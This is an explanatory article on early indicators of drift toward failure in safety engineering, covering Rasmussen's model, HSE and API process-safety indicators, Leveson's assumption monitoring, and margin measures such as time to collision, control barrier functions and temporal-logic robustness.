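# Early Indicators of Drift Toward Failure: Safety Margins, Near Misses and Fallback Counts

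## What drift toward failure is and what an early indicator must do

In safety engineering, drift is the gradual movement of a system's normal operation toward a safety boundary through changes that each seem acceptable. The safety boundary is the limit beyond which harm becomes possible or a guarantee of safety no longer holds. A system can drift for years without an accident, and the people who run it may see only lower costs, faster work and a clean record. Safety researchers therefore look for early indicators, which are measurements that change before the first accident. Most of what they know comes from chemical plants, nuclear power, aviation and shipping. More recent work applies the same ideas to software and AI systems.

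The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, is a standard example of drift toward failure. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traced the decisions that led to the capsize. A shipyard had installed equipment that added weight. Truck companies sent excess loads, and passenger managers let too many passengers aboard. Operations managers, short of time, transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew followed a changed docking procedure. Each of these people was trying to do a job cheaply, and none could see from their own department how much of the safety margin the others had already used up.

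### Rasmussen's model

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent decades on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory, drew the general case as a diagram in which every possible way of doing a job is a point in a bounded space. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses one edge, and the workload becomes more than staff will accept if it crosses another. The third edge is the safety boundary, the limit of functionally acceptable performance.

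Two pressures push the work toward the safety boundary. Management seeks efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers seek the way that takes the least effort to avoid overload. The work also varies as people adjust to the day's conditions, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. A random walk with a steady push toward the boundary eventually reaches it, and if the crossing is irreversible, an accident may follow.

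Rasmussen argued that people don't notice a well-designed system nearing failure because it has several layers of defence, so a breach of one layer has no visible effect. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, for instance, acid ate into the lid of the reactor vessel for years before workers found the cavity in 2002. How far one person can safely go also depends on what other people have done to the other layers. A shortcut that was harmless last year because a colleague checked the work may be dangerous now that the colleague has taken a shortcut too. The final error matters rather little in a system in this state because, as Rasmussen argued, without it some other normal variation would very likely trigger the accident at another time.

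Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies. If engineers widen the gap between normal work and loss of control, people tend to adapt and use up the extra margin. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure, but only while someone keeps them going. He had more hope for identifying the boundary explicitly and making it visible to the people who work near it. An early indicator must do both because, as he put it in the language of control engineering, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

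Rasmussen supported his model with court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. These were all disasters, so they cannot show how often drift ends harmlessly. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift and the habit of "flirting with the margin". The simulation shows that the model is coherent, but it was built from Rasmussen's diagram and so could hardly have refuted it. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) points out that the diagram does not specify which variables to record, in what units, or where the boundaries lie. Anyone who wants to measure drift has to supply these details.

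### The terms, with a lift as the example

A passenger lift is enough to illustrate the vocabulary. Suppose its plate permits 630 kg and the people inside weigh 480 kg. The *margin* is the measured distance between the current state and the safety boundary, in stated units: here 150 kg, if we take the plate as the boundary. (The rope would in fact hold a good deal more, and where to put the boundary is always a choice that somebody has to defend.)

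A *lagging indicator* is a count or rate of harm that has already occurred, such as lift passengers injured per year. A *leading indicator* changes before the harm occurs, such as the number of broken wires in the hoist rope, though specialists dispute where the line between the two runs. A *precursor* is an event or condition that forms part of an accident sequence but stopped short of the accident, as when a lift halts ten centimetres above the landing and the doors open, but nobody trips. A *safety fallback* is a device or controller that takes over as the system approaches a limit. In a lift, wedges clamp the car to its guide rails when it runs too fast. Every overspeed is a *demand* on the wedges, an occasion that requires them to act. *Exposure* is the amount of operation by which one divides a count to get a rate. Five clampings in ten thousand trips is a thousand times the rate of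 five in ten million.

A margin can shrink because the system moves toward the limit or because the limit moves toward the system. Krasnovsky separates these cases in a software service that retries failed calls, where retries may make up at most 50% of all attempts. In each of two test runs, retries made up 16.67% of attempts, leaving a margin of 33.33 percentage points. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and risen to it in the other, so the margin alone did not show which way the system was moving. When Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20%, the margin dropped to 3.33 points although the software's behavior had not changed.

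### What a verified envelope promises

Some systems have a *verified envelope*, the set of states or actions proved to satisfy a safety specification, given a model of the world and its assumptions. For the lift, it would be the range of loads and speeds for which an engineer's calculation shows that the wedges stop the car in time.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with guarantees of this kind, using three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If rust thins the rope below the diameter the engineer assumed, the lift is no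 longer safe, even though the calculation is still correct.

A footnote in the same paper quantifies this dependence. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps of operation, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Then we should expect the system to meet its specification with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if the error chance is one in a million per step, but about 37% if it is one in a thousand, even though the proof is the same.

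So a system inside a verified envelope can still drift in a way that doesn't show up in the proof, because the world moves away from the model. Operators can track this drift through the *assumption margin*, the distance between what they observe and the limit that the proof assumed. If the calculation requires a rope at least 10 mm thick and the gauge reads 10.4 mm, the margin is 0.4 mm. They can measure it only if somebody has written the assumption down in testable form. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees in 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. They report that researchers rarely specify assumptions precisely, and that those about sensing and perception are often the vaguest.

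Engineers can check some assumptions while the system runs. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses such checks to extend guarantees from an abstract vehicle model to real self-driving software. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that engineers cannot directly monitor every verified property in a running system. Some proofs will therefore rest on conditions that engineers cannot check directly.

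### Why accident counts warn too late

An organisation with no accidents in ten years has learned less about its risk than it may think. Surgeons face the same problem with rare complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule of three, a formula by the statistician Hanley. If a complication has not occurred in $n$ patients, and $n$ exceeds 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$.

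Suppose accidents occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. At 95% confidence, we reject any rate that gives less than a 5% chance of no accidents, so the highest rate we cannot reject satisfies $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$. That gives $\lambda T = \ln 20 \approx 3$, or $\lambda \approx 3/T$. Ten years without an accident are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3 a year, or one accident every three years and four months.

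This is a bound, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid rather than conservative, by starting from everything already known about the risk and then updating on the accident-free record. That seems right, and it strengthens the case for other indicators, because narrowing the range requires evidence beyond the accident count.

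Drift also violates the assumption that the accident rate is constant. Suppose the true rate has doubled every two years. By the same calculation, ten years without an accident are then compatible, at 95% confidence, with a current rate of about 1.1 accidents a year. Much of the record comes from the early, safer years, which tell us little about the current rate.

People nevertheless read the record as reassurance. In the years before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had documented erosion of the seals in its booster rockets, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers now make the same inference when they treat a model's passing its evaluations and running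 without incident as validation of both the model and the evaluations. They argue by analogy with three well-documented disasters, and acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but cannot show how often it ends in failure.

More exposure without failure supports a lower bound on the failure rate. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, so its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. "Probably" here means about 63% confidence; at 95% confidence, the bound is three per million miles. The inference no longer holds if conditions change, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

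Pooling data from many sites also helps, but it gives a rate for the industry rather than for any one site. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, describes a "zoom effect" in which an industry may have enough deaths for a meaningful yearly rate, while a single site within it goes many years without one. The manager of that site has to count something more frequent. For the rarest and worst accidents, Rasmussen recommended monitoring the defences one by one. If two independent defences each fail on one demand in a hundred, both fail together on one in ten thousand. That combined rate is too low to measure directly, but a few hundred demands or tests of each defence will give a usable estimate of its own failure rate. The calculation assumes that the defences are independent, but the same budget cut can weaken both.

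### Four tests for an indicator

Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* and concluded that many indicators used in industry produce a number whose relation to accident processes is at least questionable. An indicator is worth acting on if it is causally linked to the accident, gives enough warning to act, is sensitive to realistic changes, and has a tolerable rate of false alarms.

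The causal link comes first because a precise measurement of the wrong thing does harm. Hopkins notes that before the Esso gas plant at Longford, Australia, exploded, it had an impeccable rate of lost-time injuries but managed its major hazards quite poorly. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so the low injury rate was accurate but had almost no bearing on the danger. To pass this test, an indicator needs a stated causal path from what it measures to the accident it is meant to warn of.

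Lead time is the interval between an indicator's alarm and the failure it warns of. How much is needed depends on how long the remedy takes. If a worn rope will last another five months and a replacement takes two weeks, a quarterly inspection is frequent enough. A weekly review, however accurate, is too slow for an automated system that can go from its first odd action to damage within a minute.

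Analysts can calculate an indicator's sensitivity in advance. If a plant's accident rate rises tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2 a year, about 82% of the following years will still have no accident. But if drift causes a relief valve at the same plant to open sixty times a year instead of forty, the change is easy to detect. At the old rate, chance alone would produce sixty or more openings in only about one year in five hundred.

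More sensitive indicators tend to raise more false alarms, which are easy to overlook in hindsight. After an explosion, investigators nearly always find earlier signs, but those signs were useful warnings only if they were less common at plants that did not explode. False alarms also increase with the number of things watched. A company that checks one indicator monthly at 100 sound sites, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, can expect 60 false alarms a year. In 250 paired tests by Krasnovsky, one way of representing processor use detected a gradual shift about 50 seconds sooner, on average, than another. It also raised alarms in 9 of the 250 undisturbed runs, compared with 6 for the other method. With a stricter threshold that brought both to 6, the advantage fell to about 39 seconds. The experiment did not measure whether 39 seconds would have been enough to prevent a service failure.

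## Choosing what to measure

An indicator needs a causal link to a particular accident, so the natural way to choose one is to start with the accident and work backward. Each site's indicators then come from its own hazards. Managers would often prefer a short list of warning signs that works for any plant, but Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, observes that decades of work on such lists have brought little progress and that effective general indicators may not exist. An overflowing storage tank is a simple example of how to derive indicators from a hazard.

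### Working backward from an overfilled tank

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote a procedure for choosing what to measure jointly with the chemical industry's trade association. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006) applies the procedure to a storage site with two farms of 80 tanks each. Ships unload petrol, methanol, sulphuric acid and other liquids at a jetty, and staff pump them through fixed pipelines to the tanks.

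Choosing what to measure begins with listing the ways a tank could overflow. HSE names poor communication, failed instruments, wrong routing and faulty gauging. Each becomes an accident sequence once we fill in the order of events. For example, a ship's crew keeps pumping because nobody passes on the message to stop. An operator opens the valve to a tank that is already nearly full. Or a level gauge sticks, and the operator believes the screen when it shows room for another hundred cubic metres.

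Next we list the safeguards that should prevent or contain a spill in each sequence. A high-level alarm should sound in all of them. Suppose the tank also has a valve that shuts off the flow automatically at a slightly higher level, and a bund, which is a wall or bank that holds spilled liquid. Writing out the sequences can reveal a safeguard that wouldn't work when needed. If the alarm takes its reading from the gauge the operator is watching, a stuck gauge will mislead the operator and also keep the alarm from sounding.

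Then we ask how each layer can decay and what measurement would show it. HSE suggests versions of the measures for planning, communication and alarms, and the others are based on the same reasoning.

| Safety layer | How it can decay | A measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the transfer | Procedures go out of date; experienced staff leave | Transfers that do not go as planned, per 1,000 transfers |
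| Communication between ship and shore | Crews skip steps when a ship is late | Share of transfers that staff authorised before pumping began |
| Level gauge | The mechanism sticks or its calibration shifts | Gap in millimetres between the gauge and a manual measurement |
| High-level alarm | The sensor fails silently; someone raises the trigger level | Share of alarms that fail a test at the original trigger level |
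| Automatic shut-off valve | The valve sticks; someone leaves it bypassed | Closing time in tests; hours spent in bypass |
| Bund | The wall cracks; someone leaves the drain open | Share of inspections that find a crack or an open drain |

Somebody must also decide how bad a reading has to be before it should be reported to senior managers. HSE calls this point the tolerance and wants the management team to set it, not the person responsible for the activity. A technician who is behind on alarm tests, for example, is badly placed to judge how much delay is acceptable.

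### A pair of indicators for each control

HSE groups the layers into controls such as staff competence, operating procedures, communication, and instruments and alarms. Each control has one lagging indicator, which shows whether the control failed to deliver its result, and one or two leading indicators, which show whether people are doing the work that keeps it effective. For instruments and alarms, the lagging indicator is the number that fail to operate as designed, in use or in testing. The leading indicators are the percentages of tests and of repairs that staff complete on schedule. HSE also considered counting overfilled tanks, but decided against it because the broader count of failed alarms already includes the relevant cases.

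The paired indicators can be checked against each other. If staff complete every test and repair on time and alarms still fail, the maintenance programme is ineffective. If tests run late and alarms don't fail, HSE suggests that the leading indicator is probably too far removed from the control that matters. This second inference is risky because late tests with few known failures are also expected early in a drift toward failure, and a site that tests less will find fewer failures. The inference is reasonable only where failures are common enough for their absence to be informative.

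Percentages can also hide a tank whose alarm repeatedly goes untested. If each of the 160 tanks has one alarm and staff test 95% of them on schedule, eight alarms go untested. The percentage is the same whether staff miss a different eight each quarter or the same eight for three years.

HSE's method is good at catching the slow neglect of known controls, and it needs little new data because plants usually collect most of it already for other purposes. It is worse at catching dangers that arise while every control works as specified.

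### Does it matter whether an indicator leads or lags?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found that HSE uses the labels "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. HSE's formal definition of a leading indicator covers weaknesses found in routine checks, so an alarm that fails a routine test counts as one. In HSE's worked example, the same failed test counts toward a lagging indicator. HSE's examples also treat completed tests as leading, although the formal definition doesn't cover them.

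Hopkins did not think the terms "leading" and "lagging" were worth redefining. He argued that, whichever term is used, the events counted must happen often enough to give a meaningful rate, so that a change in the rate is evidence about how well the site manages safety. He preferred to count controls that fail in use, because each such failure brings the site closer to an accident. Where these failures are too rare, the analyst should count earlier events in the accident sequence, going back only as far as needed to find events that are frequent enough.

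Suppose staff at the storage site test each of the 160 alarms once a year, and the share that fail rises from 2% to 6%. Failed tests then go from about three a year to about ten, which a manager would notice. Suppose also that a tank reaches its alarm level by mistake twice a year. If we ignore the shut-off valve, the expected frequency of overflows rises from one in 25 years to one in about eight, but a manager who waits for overflows may see none for years.

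Indicators should be no further back from results than necessary, because activity is weaker evidence of safety. Hopkins's example is Chinese coal mining, which by his figure killed well over 10,000 miners a year. If the industry doubled its safety audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that safety had improved. He also distinguished performance indicators from warnings. Before the explosion at the Longford gas plant, for example, equipment became unusually cold. A single event like this can't be tracked as a rate, but the company should have acted on it.

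The journal *Safety Science* published a special issue of replies to Hopkins, but the dispute continued. Reviewing the field a decade later, Swuste and colleagues found that some researchers had abandoned the distinction between leading and lagging indicators, while professional guidance and regulations kept it. They also argued that the distinction implies a logical connection between the two kinds of indicator, which nobody had yet demonstrated. They found little published empirical research on the subject.

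Hopkins seems right about the labels, but frequency cannot be the only criterion. Failures in use are the most direct evidence, but they arrive last, so a site that relies on them may have little time to respond. His criterion also applies only to counts, whereas an engineer measuring the thickness of a tank wall needs one good reading rather than a yearly rate.

### Injury rates and the Baker Panel

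Confusion over leading and lagging indicators can hide a worse mistake, measuring the wrong hazard. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a panel chaired by James Baker examined safety at the company's American refineries. Hopkins reports that one of the panel's main findings was that BP should not use injury rates to measure process safety, meaning its control over fires, explosions and toxic releases. The refinery's injury record had looked good before the explosion, as Longford's had, with a recordable injury rate a third of the industry average.

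The Baker Panel also criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thought this confused two separate issues, since the problem with BP's injury rate was the kind of hazard it measured. A leading indicator of falls, such as the share of ladders inspected on time, would have provided no more information about explosions. The panel's own central proposal was a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries.

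### API's four tiers

The recommendations that followed Texas City helped produce a common industry scheme. API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2021), the third edition of the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, sorts indicators into four tiers. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, uses the same tiers and explains them in detail.

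An overflow belongs in Tier 1 if it releases more than a threshold quantity of the substance within any one hour. Tier 1 also includes any event in which the process causes a death, an official evacuation of the community, or a fire with at least $100,000 in direct costs. Tier 2 covers smaller releases and lesser harm, including fires that cost between $2,500 and $100,000. Tier 3 covers events that challenged the safety layers but did not reach Tier 2, such as a liquid level above its safe operating limit, a leak below the Tier 2 threshold, or a demand on the shut-off valve. Tier 4 covers the condition of the management system and whether people consistently do their tasks correctly (operating discipline).

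The upper tiers include releases as well as injuries, so a large spill can count even if nobody is hurt. CCPS treats a release as evidence of weak protection even when the bund contains it. CCPS also acknowledges that no definite line separates leading from lagging indicators in the lower tiers.

Companies can compare themselves on the upper two tiers because they all use the same definitions. They divide the number of events by total work hours and multiply by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 full-time workers work in a year. Two Tier 1 events in a million hours give a rate of 0.4. Tier 1 events also receive severity points in five categories, so one event can score from 1 to 135.

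Work hours are a poor measure of exposure to overfilling, because a terminal can lower its event rate by hiring more office staff without filling its tanks any more safely. Tier 1 and Tier 2 events are already losses of containment, so early warning has to come from Tiers 3 and 4. Each site must choose its own measures for those tiers, and a site that chooses the wrong ones can meet the scheme's requirements and still miss the hazard.

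### Monitoring the assumptions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised how HSE, API and similar bodies identify indicators. Most of their guidance starts from a hazard analysis, and she argued that it treats accidents as chains of component failures and leaves out indirect interactions and organisational causes. She proposed monitoring the assumptions behind engineers' claim that the system is safe. She defined a leading indicator as a warning sign that such an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak.

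Suppose a tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and its alarm sounds at 90% full. The engineer assumed that no ship would pump faster than 200 cubic metres an hour, which leaves 30 minutes between the alarm and an overflow. A customer then sends a newer ship that pumps at 400, and the 30 minutes become 15. If an operator needs 20 minutes to reach and close a manual valve, the alarm no longer gives enough time. Yet the alarm passes every test, staff complete all maintenance on schedule, and the change would not appear in Tiers 1 to 3 unless someone had already set a limit on flow.

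In its worked example, HSE considered counting the transfers in which staff confirmed the pumping rate, but preferred to count authorisations because these should include the other checks. Staff can properly confirm and authorise a rate that is too fast for the alarm, so neither count would detect this problem.

Leveson asks people to write down, for each indicator, the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds. Here the assumption is that the flow stays at or below 200 cubic metres an hour, the check is a flow-meter reading at the start of each transfer, and the action is to slow the pump. A single reading of 400 is enough to show that the assumption has failed, so this kind of indicator doesn't depend on frequent events. Leveson also recommends "signposts", foreseeable changes that trigger a planned review, such as a contract with a new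 shipping company.

Her real cases follow the same pattern. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, staff turned off the refrigeration for the stored methyl isocyanate and raised the high-temperature alarm threshold to match. The alarm could have passed a test at its new threshold, even though the assumption that the chemical stayed cold was now false. Before two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, safety depended on having two air traffic controllers on duty, but for some time only one had been working at night.

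Analysts still have to choose which assumptions to check. Leveson distrusts estimates of likelihood, citing Boeing's estimate that the 787 would have one battery incident in ten million flight hours, when two occurred in the first 52,000. She would ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, and then rank the resulting indicators by the severity of the hazard.

This guards against dismissing a hazard too early, but almost any assumption about people or equipment could fail over thirty years, so the list may grow long. Leveson herself notes that NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month before the loss of *Columbia*, and none proved useful in predicting the accident. HSE's limit of three indicators per control is crude by comparison, but managers are more likely to read a shorter list. Leveson's evidence, like Rasmussen's, also comes largely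 from accidents.

A site could reasonably use all three methods. HSE's method suits the routine upkeep of controls, API's upper tiers allow comparison between companies, and Leveson's method is the most likely to catch a change outside the controls. Leaving out the flow-rate check on the tank farm would be hard to justify, because the check costs almost nothing.

### What happens when a count becomes a target

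Even a well-chosen indicator can lose its value once pay or reputation depends on it. At Texas City, according to Hopkins, half of the bonus for most of the workforce depended on cost leadership and a tenth on safety, measured by recordable injuries. The injury rate improved so much in 2004 that BP made an additional payment to everyone at the site. Three people had died there that year, two of them in process-related accidents, but the official injury rate excludes deaths. Losses of containment, which didn't affect anyone's bonus, had risen by 52% in two years.

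The Baker Panel recommended linking a significant part of pay to process safety. Hopkins supported the idea but warned that it would give people a reason to manage the measure instead of the hazard. He considered counts of safety activity the most vulnerable to this. A manager with a target for the number of people trained can in good conscience meet it by shortening the course, but no one can improve a count of equipment failures without either reducing the failures or concealing them.

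People can also lower a failure count less dishonestly, by changing what counts as a failure. They are likely to argue over any such definition when a bonus depends on the count. The Baker Panel's definition of a fire, for example, included a shorted 120-volt switch and soot inside a distillation tower, but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin.

Even a justified change in definitions can disrupt a trend. In 2021 API and CCPS moved outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to the lowest category of Tier 2, and stopped counting releases of moderate acids and bases in Tier 2. They had found that corrosive spills tended to do less damage than toxic or flammable ones. CCPS notes that the change may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount released. A company comparing 2020 with 2022 should first reclassify the older events under the new rules.

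Near-miss counts are especially unreliable because they depend on people volunteering information. Suppose a site has 100 near misses a year and staff report 30. Managers set a target for fewer near misses, and the next year there are 120 but staff report only 18. The recorded figure has fallen by 40% while the real one has risen by 20%. Conversely, CCPS notes that reports often increase when a company starts a near-miss programme, and regards this as a good sign at first because people are paying more attention.

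This helps to explain why API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use at individual facilities. CCPS explains that Tiers 3 and 4 are too specific to each facility for benchmarking. For example, one terminal may set its shut-off valves to close when a tank is 90% full and another at 95%. The first will probably record more demands even though it keeps more room in its tanks. It would look worse in a public ranking, and its managers could improve its rank by raising the level at which the valves close.

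CCPS allows sites to report these measures to their local public. If a site chooses not to, its neighbours see only the Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts, which are often too small at a single site to show a trend.

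## Measuring the distance to a safety boundary

Unlike an accident count, a safety margin has a value at every moment, so a manager can see it shrink even in a year when nothing goes wrong. But the same situation can have several margins, some reassuring and others alarming, so it matters what each one leaves out.

### Two cars with the same gap

Suppose a car drives at a steady 15 m/s and another follows 40 m behind. The follower drives at 20 m/s in one case and 30 m/s in the other, so the gap closes at 5 m/s or 15 m/s. Both cars can brake at up to 8 m/s², a plausible figure for a dry road. In the formulas below, $d$ is the gap, $v$ is the closing speed and $a$ is the maximum braking deceleration.

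| Margin | Formula | Closing at 5 m/s | Closing at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | $d$ | 40 m | 40 m |
| Time to collision | $d/v$ | 8 s | 2.7 s |
| Required braking | $v^2/2d$ | 0.31 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| Share of available braking | $v^2/2da$ | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Time left before full braking must begin | $(d - v^2/2a)/v$ | 7.7 s | 1.7 s |

Distance alone hides the difference between the two cases. It is still the basis for the other margins, and it has an exact general form, the signed distance. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define it for any state $x$ and any set $S$, which we can take to be the set of safe states:

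$$\text{Dist}(x,S) = \begin{cases} \text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest point outside } S & \text{if } x \text{ is in } S \\ -(\text{distance from } x \text{ to } S) & \text{if } x \text{ is not in } S \end{cases}$$

A positive value is the room left, and a negative value is how far the system has gone past the boundary.

Time to violation is the distance to the boundary divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. It is infinite when the distance isn't shrinking. For vehicles, this is the time to collision, which Hayward (1972) proposed in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* as a unit for detecting near misses objectively.

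Braking at a constant rate $a$ removes a closing speed $v$ over a distance of $v^2/2a$, so a driver who has only $d$ metres must brake at a rate of at least $v^2/2d$. Tripling the closing speed at the same distance cuts the time to collision to a third but multiplies the required braking by nine.

The Brake Threat Number is the required braking divided by the available braking. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, though steering might. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses 0.8 as its pass limit, alongside a time to collision of 1 s.

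The same ratio works outside traffic. At the storage tank, an operator needs 20 minutes to close the valve. That is 67% of the time available at the assumed flow and 133% at the newer ship's flow, even though the distance to the brim is the same in both cases.

### Where time to collision misleads

Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, reviewed dozens of such measures and found that time to collision works well when one car follows another but much less well elsewhere. At an intersection, two cars may be due at the same spot at slightly different times. A simple model that treats each car as a point then predicts no contact, so the time to collision is infinite even if the cars will miss each other by only half a second.

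Time to collision is also a poor measure of the danger of tailgating. A car driving at 30.1 m/s, 5 m behind another at 30 m/s, has a time to collision of 50 s. *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) therefore adds a margin based on how much time the rear driver would have to react if the front driver braked. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the tailgater has about 0.15 s to react, which is far too little for a human.

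No single number in the table covers both dangers. To detect drift toward closer following, an analyst should record the reaction time left, because when traffic flows evenly, a fleet could halve its following distances without any change in time to collision.

### Control barrier functions

Some controllers calculate a margin continuously and act on it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the usual method. An engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For $h$ to count as a control barrier function, the controller must always have some action $u$ available for which

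$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The system may approach the boundary, but it must approach more slowly as the margin shrinks. If $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ per second, a margin of 10 m may shrink by at most 5 m/s, and a margin of 5 m by at most 2.5 m/s.

For a following car, Ames and colleagues use $h = D - \tau v_f$, where $D$ is the gap, $v_f$ the follower's speed and $\tau$ the minimum time gap. With $\tau = 1.5$ s, the slower follower has a margin of $40 - 30 = 10$ m. The gap is closing at 5 m/s, exactly the permitted rate, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If the gap were 35 m, the margin would be 5 m and the car would have to brake at at least 1.7 m/s². A safety filter can enforce this limit by choosing the permitted action closest to the normal controller's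 output.

The faster follower has a margin of $40 - 45 = -5$ m. It has broken the 1.5-second rule, even though moderate braking would still prevent a crash. To recover at the required rate, it would have to brake at 11.7 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² available. So this $h$ is not a valid barrier function for a car with limited brakes.

When actuators are limited, Ames and colleagues start from an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define $h$ as the smallest value a safety measure would take if the system began the manoeuvre now. If the measure is the gap, and the follower brakes at 8 m/s² while the front car keeps its speed, the smallest gap would be 38.4 m for the slower follower and 25.9 m for the faster one. These margins are in metres, like the original gap, but they also account for speed and braking.

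### Reachability values

A fixed manoeuvre may not be the best one available, and the front car may not keep its speed. Reachability analysis allows for both by treating safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the system away from failure, and the disturbance, which is everything outside its control, tries to force it there. *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) describes the calculation in these terms. The value of the game from state $x$ is

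$$V(x) = \text{the smallest } l \text{ along the path, under best control and worst disturbance},$$

where $l$ is the signed distance to failure. If $V$ is positive, some way of controlling the system keeps it safe against every disturbance within the assumed bounds. If $V$ is negative, the disturbance can force a failure however well the controller responds.

In the worst disturbance for our two cars, the front driver brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 14.1 m. The follower's best response is to brake equally hard at once. The slower follower stops in 25 m, so the gap never falls below $40 + 14.1 - 25 = 29.1$ m. The faster follower needs 56.3 m, which gives $40 + 14.1 - 56.3 = -2.2$ m, so the cars would collide even if the driver reacted perfectly. Yet by the simpler measure, this driver was using only 35% of the available braking.

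Reachability values and barrier functions are closely related. *CN-CBF* (2026), a paper on robots moving among obstacles, trains a neural network to act as a barrier function, using a reachability value as the training target.

Reachability gives the most complete margin of those described so far, but it depends on how severe a disturbance the analyst assumes. An assumption that is too mild leaves out real dangers, while one that is too severe makes the margin negative on most days of ordinary operation, so deterioration becomes hard to see. An analyst monitoring drift should keep the assumption fixed from month to month.

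### Requirements that involve time

Many safety rules concern a sequence of events. At the storage site, for example, the level must never exceed 950 cubic metres, and the inflow must fall below 20 cubic metres an hour within 10 minutes of an alarm. Engineers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on measurements over time. The *robustness* of a run is a number that measures how far the run was from breaking the rule.

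Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out the standard rules for calculating it:

| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Value $s$ is at least $c$ | $s - c$ |
| Value $s$ is at most $c$ | $c - s$ |
| Both A and B | The smaller of the two robustness values |
| Either A or B | The larger of the two |
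| A holds throughout an interval | The smallest value in the interval |
| A holds at some moment in an interval | The largest value in the interval |

Suppose the level peaks at 930 cubic metres during one transfer. The first part of the rule then has a robustness of 20 cubic metres. After the alarm, the flow stays high for nine minutes and then drops to 5 cubic metres an hour, so the second part has a robustness of 15 cubic metres an hour. Robustness is positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if the run violated it.

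Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a signal has robustness $\varepsilon$, any other signal that stays within $\varepsilon$ of it at every moment also satisfies the requirement. The calculated robustness is therefore a lower bound on how much disturbance the run could tolerate.

This guarantee covers errors in the measured value but not delays. In our example, the flow dropped one minute before the deadline, and a slightly slower operator would have broken the rule. The robustness of 15 cubic metres an hour does not reflect how little time was left, so the analyst should record the spare minute as a separate margin.

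### Comparing margins in different units

The rule for "both A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, here 20 cubic metres and 15 cubic metres an hour. This comparison has no physical meaning. If we measured the flow in litres an hour, its robustness would be 15,000, and the level's 20 would become the smaller value without any change at the tank. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem and notes that one component can completely mask another.

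The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a known operating range, as *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) recommends. Dividing the level margin by the permitted 950 cubic metres gives 0.02, and dividing the flow margin by its limit of 20 gives 0.75, so the level is now clearly closer to its limit than the flow is.

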